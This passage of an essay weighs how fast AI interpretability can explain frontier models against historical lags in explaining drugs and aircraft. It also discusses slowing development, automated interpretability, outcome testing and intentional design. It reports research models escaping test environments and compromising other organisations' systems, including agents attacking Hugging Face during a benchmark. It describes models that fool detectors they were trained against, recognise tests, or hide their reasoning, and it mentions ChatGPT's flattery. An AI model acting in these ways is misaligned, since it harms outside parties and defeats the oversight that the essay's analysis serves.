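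The other paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. That rate is low, but Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main example, has about 459,000 of these neurons. If 1% of them did this at each token, that would make nearly 4,600 ambiguous contributions, though many neurons contribute very little at any moment.

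Shone and Dunlap also show how a description can be accurate and still miss something important. One neuron in the Llama model adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An existing automatic description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also quotes two sceptics. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who is hopeful about interpretability, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and complained that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Goodfire also stands to gain from optimism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s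 Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Even if every neuron is readable, researchers still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related ideas, which is encouraging, but recalling a fact is one of the simplest things a model does.

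### Faster progress and less written reasoning

Meanwhile, the models keep changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 it put the best model at about an hour and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, nearly four doublings in a year. The estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks difficult enough for the model, but even the lower end of its range, 6 hours, would mean progress had sped up. Developers have released stronger models since.

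METR found a sharper acceleration in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures cover only how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's own code, so they don't show that models in general are improving seven times faster.

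Interpretability has no comparable curve. Its tools reach new models quickly. For example, Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. But researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each new family of models, and they can't assume, as aircraft engineers usually could, that what they learned about the previous family still holds.

Models are also doing more of their reasoning where people can't easily read it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can reason without writing out the steps may still write out most of them, so this alone doesn't show that developers are missing more misbehaviour. It does mean that reading the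 chain of thought, the easy method that explained Gemini's behaviour in 2025, is becoming less dependable, and that interpretability researchers have more work to do.

### Why there is no agreed figure for coverage

Cammarata says researchers can understand most neurons, while Hilton says they understand less than 0.01% of a model's inner workings. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata is describing individual parts and Hilton is describing everything the parts do together. Researchers would have to agree on what to count before they could calculate how much of a model they understand.

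*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three stages: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. The paper, written by researchers from many universities and companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists unsolved problems at every stage. People can count drugs, even though they disagree about how much evidence is enough to call a drug's target known. Researchers can't yet count a model's parts in the same way, because they have not settled whether those parts are neurons, features or something else.

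They do report several other figures that are easy to mistake for coverage.

| Measure | Reported result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | At least 65% for features in Claude 3 Sonnet; 60–80% for natural language autoencoders | The missing part may be the important part |
| Features found | Up to 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet | Random networks also yield features with plausible names |
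| Prompts with a useful circuit | About a quarter, for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Researchers choose the prompts and judge the results |
| Neurons adding one concept at a time | About 99% or more of sampled cases | Says little about how neurons work together |
| Successful audits | Three teams out of four | The researchers had planted the problem |

Variance explained, the most tempting of these measures because it is already a percentage, can overstate how much of a model researchers understand. The patterns that the Jacobian lens reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, yet Claude can hardly solve problems with several steps without them. A method could in principle reproduce 90% of a model's activity and leave out everything the model needs for such problems.

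Only Anthropic's staff and people the company gives access to can read Claude's activations. Other researchers can try the same methods on models with public weights, and Anthropic has released code to help them, but they can't check Anthropic's claims about Claude. An outside supervisor may therefore be able to explain much less of Claude than Anthropic can.

A better measure would start from a random sample of what a model does in ordinary use. Researchers could explain each behaviour from the model's internal workings, then predict what the model would do if somebody changed the situation. Comparing their accuracy with that of people who had seen only the model's inputs and outputs would show how much the internal explanations add. Google DeepMind already recommends testing individual explanations with predictions that could turn out to be wrong, but nobody seems to have done this for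 a representative sample of a frontier model's behaviour. A random sample would still contain very few of the rare and dangerous actions that supervisors most need to understand.

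## What do the historical lags imply for interpretability timelines?

In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He wanted something like an MRI scan that would probably find any tendency in a model to lie or seek power, as well as more ordinary faults.

People have used large language models widely since late 2022, so if he is right, the explanation lag will be about 7 to 12 years. That would be quick, about as long as researchers took to explain lenalidomide.

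It may still be too slow. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan would then come three to nine years after the models for which it would matter most.

### What happened to Anthropic's targets

Anthropic also set itself an earlier goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting it wouldn't require explaining the problems, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without explaining its cause. But nobody has a list of all of a model's problems, so it will be hard to tell whether the company has found most of them.

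Anthropic then set a more specific goal on 19 February 2026, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By 1 October, it would systematically assess whether Claude behaves in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act. It aimed to use interpretability to learn something that behavioural tests alone could not reveal. It had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability part, but high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying these techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

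Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October and did not attribute the decision to interpretability. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all the recent reports published with its new models include interpretability evidence. The company tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It also checked samples of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped the routine checks. Anthropic said it wanted more time to think about which goals are most effective for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

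This is weak evidence about interpretability in either direction, because the goal had no clear test. Another goal on the same list did have one. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could get past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, all concerning biological weapons. The system did at least as well as the best human attempt every time, and Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early. For interpretability, Anthropic gave no figure for how often the methods had revealed something that other tests missed.

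The deadline for interpretability may be close. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, wrote in September that auditing models was "starting to get really hard". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote him as adding that the company will need new techniques to keep up, perhaps from interpretability.

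### Two illustrations

Two simple models help show how short the lag would have to be. Neither is a forecast, and the figures for AI are invented.

The first measures how much of a product's life people spend with an explanation in hand:

share explained = (life − lag) / life, or zero if the lag is longer than the life.

Aspirin has been on sale for 127 years, and Vane explained it after 72. Suppose that a developer replaces an AI model after five months and that researchers explain it after three:

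aspirin: (127 − 72) / 127 ≈ 43%

AI model: (5 − 3) / 5 = 40%

Even if researchers worked nearly 300 times as fast as they did on aspirin, they would do slightly worse. If they took five months or more, the share would be zero. Aspirin's share also rises every year it stays on sale, and will reach half in 2043, but a model's share stops changing once its developer withdraws it. Five months may also overestimate a model's lifetime, since the ChatGPT models in OpenAI's deployment study lasted only about two and a half months each.

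The second model is about the amount there is to explain. Suppose that the complexity of frontier models doubles every year and that the part researchers can explain doubles every two years. After *t* years,

coverage = starting coverage × 2^(t/2) / 2^t = starting coverage × 2^(−t/2),

so coverage halves every two years. If it starts at 10%, it falls to 5% after two years and to about 0.3% after ten. Over those ten years the amount that researchers can explain grows 32-fold. An optimist could truthfully say that the field had made enormous progress, and a pessimist could truthfully say that people understood less and less of what they were using.

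A small change in the assumptions reverses this result. If researchers doubled the explained part every six months, coverage would double every year and rise from 10% to 100% in a little over three years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because researchers have no agreed unit for either quantity.

Both models also treat every part of an AI system as equally worth explaining. A supervisor might mainly want to know whether the system is deceiving its users, and answering that need not require explaining twice as much each time the system doubles in size. Falling coverage would be less worrying if researchers could explain the parts relevant to such questions.

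### Why AI might be explained faster

One reason to expect a short lag is the access researchers have to models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that complete access should make models easier to understand than living things, which scientists have learned a great deal about even without such access.

The historical record supports this argument, since investigators explained the Comet's failure quickly once they could reproduce it. Interpretability researchers are in an even better position because they can return a model to exactly the same state and change one thing at a time, whereas the Comet's investigators had to destroy an aircraft.

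Goodfire's essay also describes a case in which better tools might have helped. After an April 2025 update, ChatGPT began to flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model was "off", but could not trace that feeling to a cause. Goodfire thinks interpretability tools could have let them investigate. That is plausible, though nobody has shown that the tools available at the time would have found the fault.

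The field is also small. The essay's author guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time. A field that size could grow several times over in a year or two, and its effective size could grow much more if AI does some of the work. Goodfire already uses AI agents for its research.

But access isn't always enough for understanding, as the Log4j flaw and metformin show. Biology is also an odd source of comfort, since most of the longest lags in medicine are gaps in our understanding of biology.

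Outsiders also lack this access to the leading models. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that outsiders could not have discovered or verified it themselves. If only a company's own staff can do the experiments, they may reach an explanation before anyone else can accept it.

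### Why it might take longer

Developers replace AI models within months, whereas medicines stay the same while people study them. Models can also respond to being studied. They increasingly recognise tests, as earlier sections described. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector for some unwanted behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour and learn to fool the detector, making it useless.

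Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, expect the problem to get worse. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes two further kinds of opacity they warned of in June 2026. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, so that people can see the results improving without knowing why. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate with one another in ways that drift from human language, so that people may no longer understand exchanges that the agents still can.

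Operational opacity would remove one of AI researchers' current advantages, which is that people still choose a model's architecture, data and training method. If AI systems made those choices, people would know even less about a model before studying it. Interactional opacity is closer to the flash crash, because explaining each agent separately might not explain what a thousand of them do together.

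Horvitz and West also worry that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". This is the least technical of their concerns and the one with the best historical support. Drug companies have little reason to explain a medicine that already sells. If AI works well enough most of the time, its users may not pay for an explanation either. Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a danger early, and they don't think people need to understand every parameter. They also want AI systems that help build other AI systems to produce explanations people can examine.

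Such explanations would have to be true, and checking them may be difficult. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published the outside investigation on 26 August, so the incident lag was short. But according to VandeHei and Allen, the investigators had so much evidence to get through that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents."

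### Which explanations carry over?

The first illustration assumes that researchers start again with every model. If they can reuse earlier work, the relevant lifetime is that of a family of models. Suppose four models are used one after another for five months each, and researchers need eight months to explain the first. If none of that work carries over and each later model also takes eight months, no model is explained while it is still in use. If all of it carries over, people have an explanation of the model they are using for the last 12 of the 20 months, or 60% of the time.

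Explanations of earlier technologies varied a great deal in how widely they applied. Carnot's limit applied to every heat engine, but other firms could learn little about their own software from the detailed account of Knight Capital's trading failure.

For AI, general findings probably have the best chance of lasting. Goodfire's essay reports evidence that models tend to organise what they learn in similar, fairly tidy ways. Some language models, for instance, represent numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation. If later models do the same, understanding the method in one model will make it easier to understand in the next. An explanation based on how a developer trains its models may also last, as long as the developer keeps training them that way. When Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's stray replies in Russian to badly translated training data, they learned what to remove from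 the data for future models.

Detailed maps of a model's features go out of date sooner. This can happen even within one model, because the meaning of its parts may drift as training continues. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this perhaps the most challenging problem the company faces. But it also reports an encouraging result from using a probe of a model's activations to reduce the false statements the model made up. The researchers ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model while the model itself kept learning, and were surprised that the probe could still detect made-up statements in the trained model. Goodfire sells such methods, and the result covers only one behaviour in one line of models, so it doesn't show that probes still work on an entirely new model.

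Researchers could test this by explaining a behaviour in one model, using the explanation to predict what the model's successor will do, and then checking the prediction. Until they do this for many behaviours, nobody can say whether the five-month or the 20-month lifetime is the better assumption.

### Slowing development

If explanations come too slowly, one answer is to give researchers more time. In 2025 Amodei thought that nobody could stop AI progress, only steer it. He hoped that limits on chip exports would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. By September 2026 he had decided that companies must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack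 on Hugging Face had alarmed him.

His strongest argument is that researchers could now make good use of extra time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models could not yet deceive anyone very well or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

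In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked for something similar in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, which is useful even if no one has decided to do so yet.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader effort to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian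 states would build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has started on its own with a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, technology writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI* (2026).

The first illustration gives a rough idea of what these waiting periods might be worth. Suppose that the whole wait is added to a model's five-month life:

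| Waiting period | Share explained if the lag is 3 months | Share explained if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| 14 days | 45% | 0% |
| 60 days | 57% | 14% |
| 90 days | 62% | 25% |

These figures are probably too high, because a company's staff and its older models could keep working on the next model during the wait.

Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or in the wrong hands. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hardly worth discussing, and that a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal version, would total 12 to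 18 months, which is roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The legal version, which Congress has not passed, is therefore much more serious than the voluntary one.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposes to set the speed of a race Anthropic is winning, and that the company was preparing to go public when he first proposed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by competing at the front. Both objections are reasons for somebody other than Anthropic to decide how much is enough, though neither shows that slowing down would fail.

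Slowing AI development by a year or two would probably help researchers trace particular failures much more than it would help them explain how a frontier model works as a whole. That is longer than many of the incident lags in the historical record but shorter than every explanation lag except the reactor's, which was negative because the explanation came first.

### Automating interpretability

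Another answer is to speed up interpretability research by automating it. If AI systems do more and more of the research that drives AI progress, human researchers working at a human pace will fall behind, however many there are. AI systems could work on interpretability too, and each new model would be a better researcher. Goodfire expects its tools to keep up with frontier models for this reason. In the second illustration, automation is the most obvious way for the explained part to double as fast as the complexity.

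Automation can save a lot of time. When Anthropic searched for ways around its own safeguards, an automated system took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what outside testers had found over weeks or months.

But that task, like a computer-checked proof, is easy to check, since an attempt either gets past the safeguard or doesn't. An explanation of a model's behaviour is much harder to check because it can sound right and be wrong. An AI system could also produce thousands of plausible explanations in a day, far more than people could review, and if it were itself misaligned, it might have a reason to leave something out. People would then be relying on explanations they couldn't account for, so what Zittrain calls intellectual debt would remain, shifted from the model to the explanations.

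The problem is smaller when an explanation yields a testable prediction, as when researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California. AI systems could propose many such explanations and run the experiments, while people checked a random sample. This would work best for behaviour that is common and harmless to provoke. It would be much harder to test a claim that a model would seize control of a data centre if it had the chance.

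### Relying on outcome testing

Perhaps people can manage without an explanation, as they do with lithium. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the best comparison for AI, at least for now, was with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. He wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration to require technical tests of frontier models.

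Testing has the longest record of success, from steamboat inspections to the arrhythmia trial, and it can begin now. Anaesthetic gases have been in use since 1846, and a regulator that required an explanation of how they work would still be waiting.

Amodei had himself given the main objection a year earlier, in a footnote to his essay on interpretability. Researchers can look for deceit by talking to a model, but a deceptive model's behaviour is unreliable evidence. He compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you would not want to depend on it.

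Aeroplanes are also a less comforting comparison than they seem, because they became reliable through decades of stable designs as well as tests. Developers replace AI models far too often to repeat this. Users' complaints made ChatGPT's early flattery problem obvious after the model had passed its tests. That was tolerable because the harm was limited and OpenAI could withdraw the update.

Outcome testing therefore looks strongest for frequent and reversible harms. Interpretability doesn't have to replace it to be useful, since even a rough tool can make a test more informative, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

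### Building models that are easier to understand

The last response is to design models to be interpretable. In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, Bryon Aragam, a statistician at the University of Chicago, says developers can build the biggest network they like "and still have interpretability baked in from the beginning." Designing models this way would avoid the explanation lag altogether, as physicists did with nuclear reactors.

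Goodfire wants to intervene during training, an approach it calls intentional design. In its example, a model is trained on maths solutions written in the language of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches it both the maths and the pirate talk. Goodfire breaks each proposed change to the model into parts, uses interpretability tools to label them, and aims to keep the maths while leaving out the pirate talk. Blocking the part labelled "pirate" doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing, so the company is developing methods that don't work against the training process. It compares ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering. A cattle breeder who could have chosen each gene might have produced the Belgian Blue's muscle without its difficult births.

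If this works, it will demonstrate some understanding in a way the other responses don't, because a developer who can predict what a model will learn from a text, and then change it, must understand at least that part of the model. Success would also be easy to measure, for example by checking whether the model talks like a pirate. But Goodfire admits that its current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviour, and that it can't intervene on anything its interpretability tools can't identify.

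The more serious objection is that using interpretability to train a model may spoil it as an independent check on the model. De Havilland made this kind of mistake when it used the same section of Comet cabin for both its strength and fatigue tests. A model trained against a detector could pass that detector's test for reasons unrelated to safety.

Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. That should help if the two sets don't miss the same things, but researchers don't yet know enough about what their tools miss to be sure. A developer would also have to keep the testing techniques out of training, even when its model was failing the tests and a competitor was about to release one that had passed.
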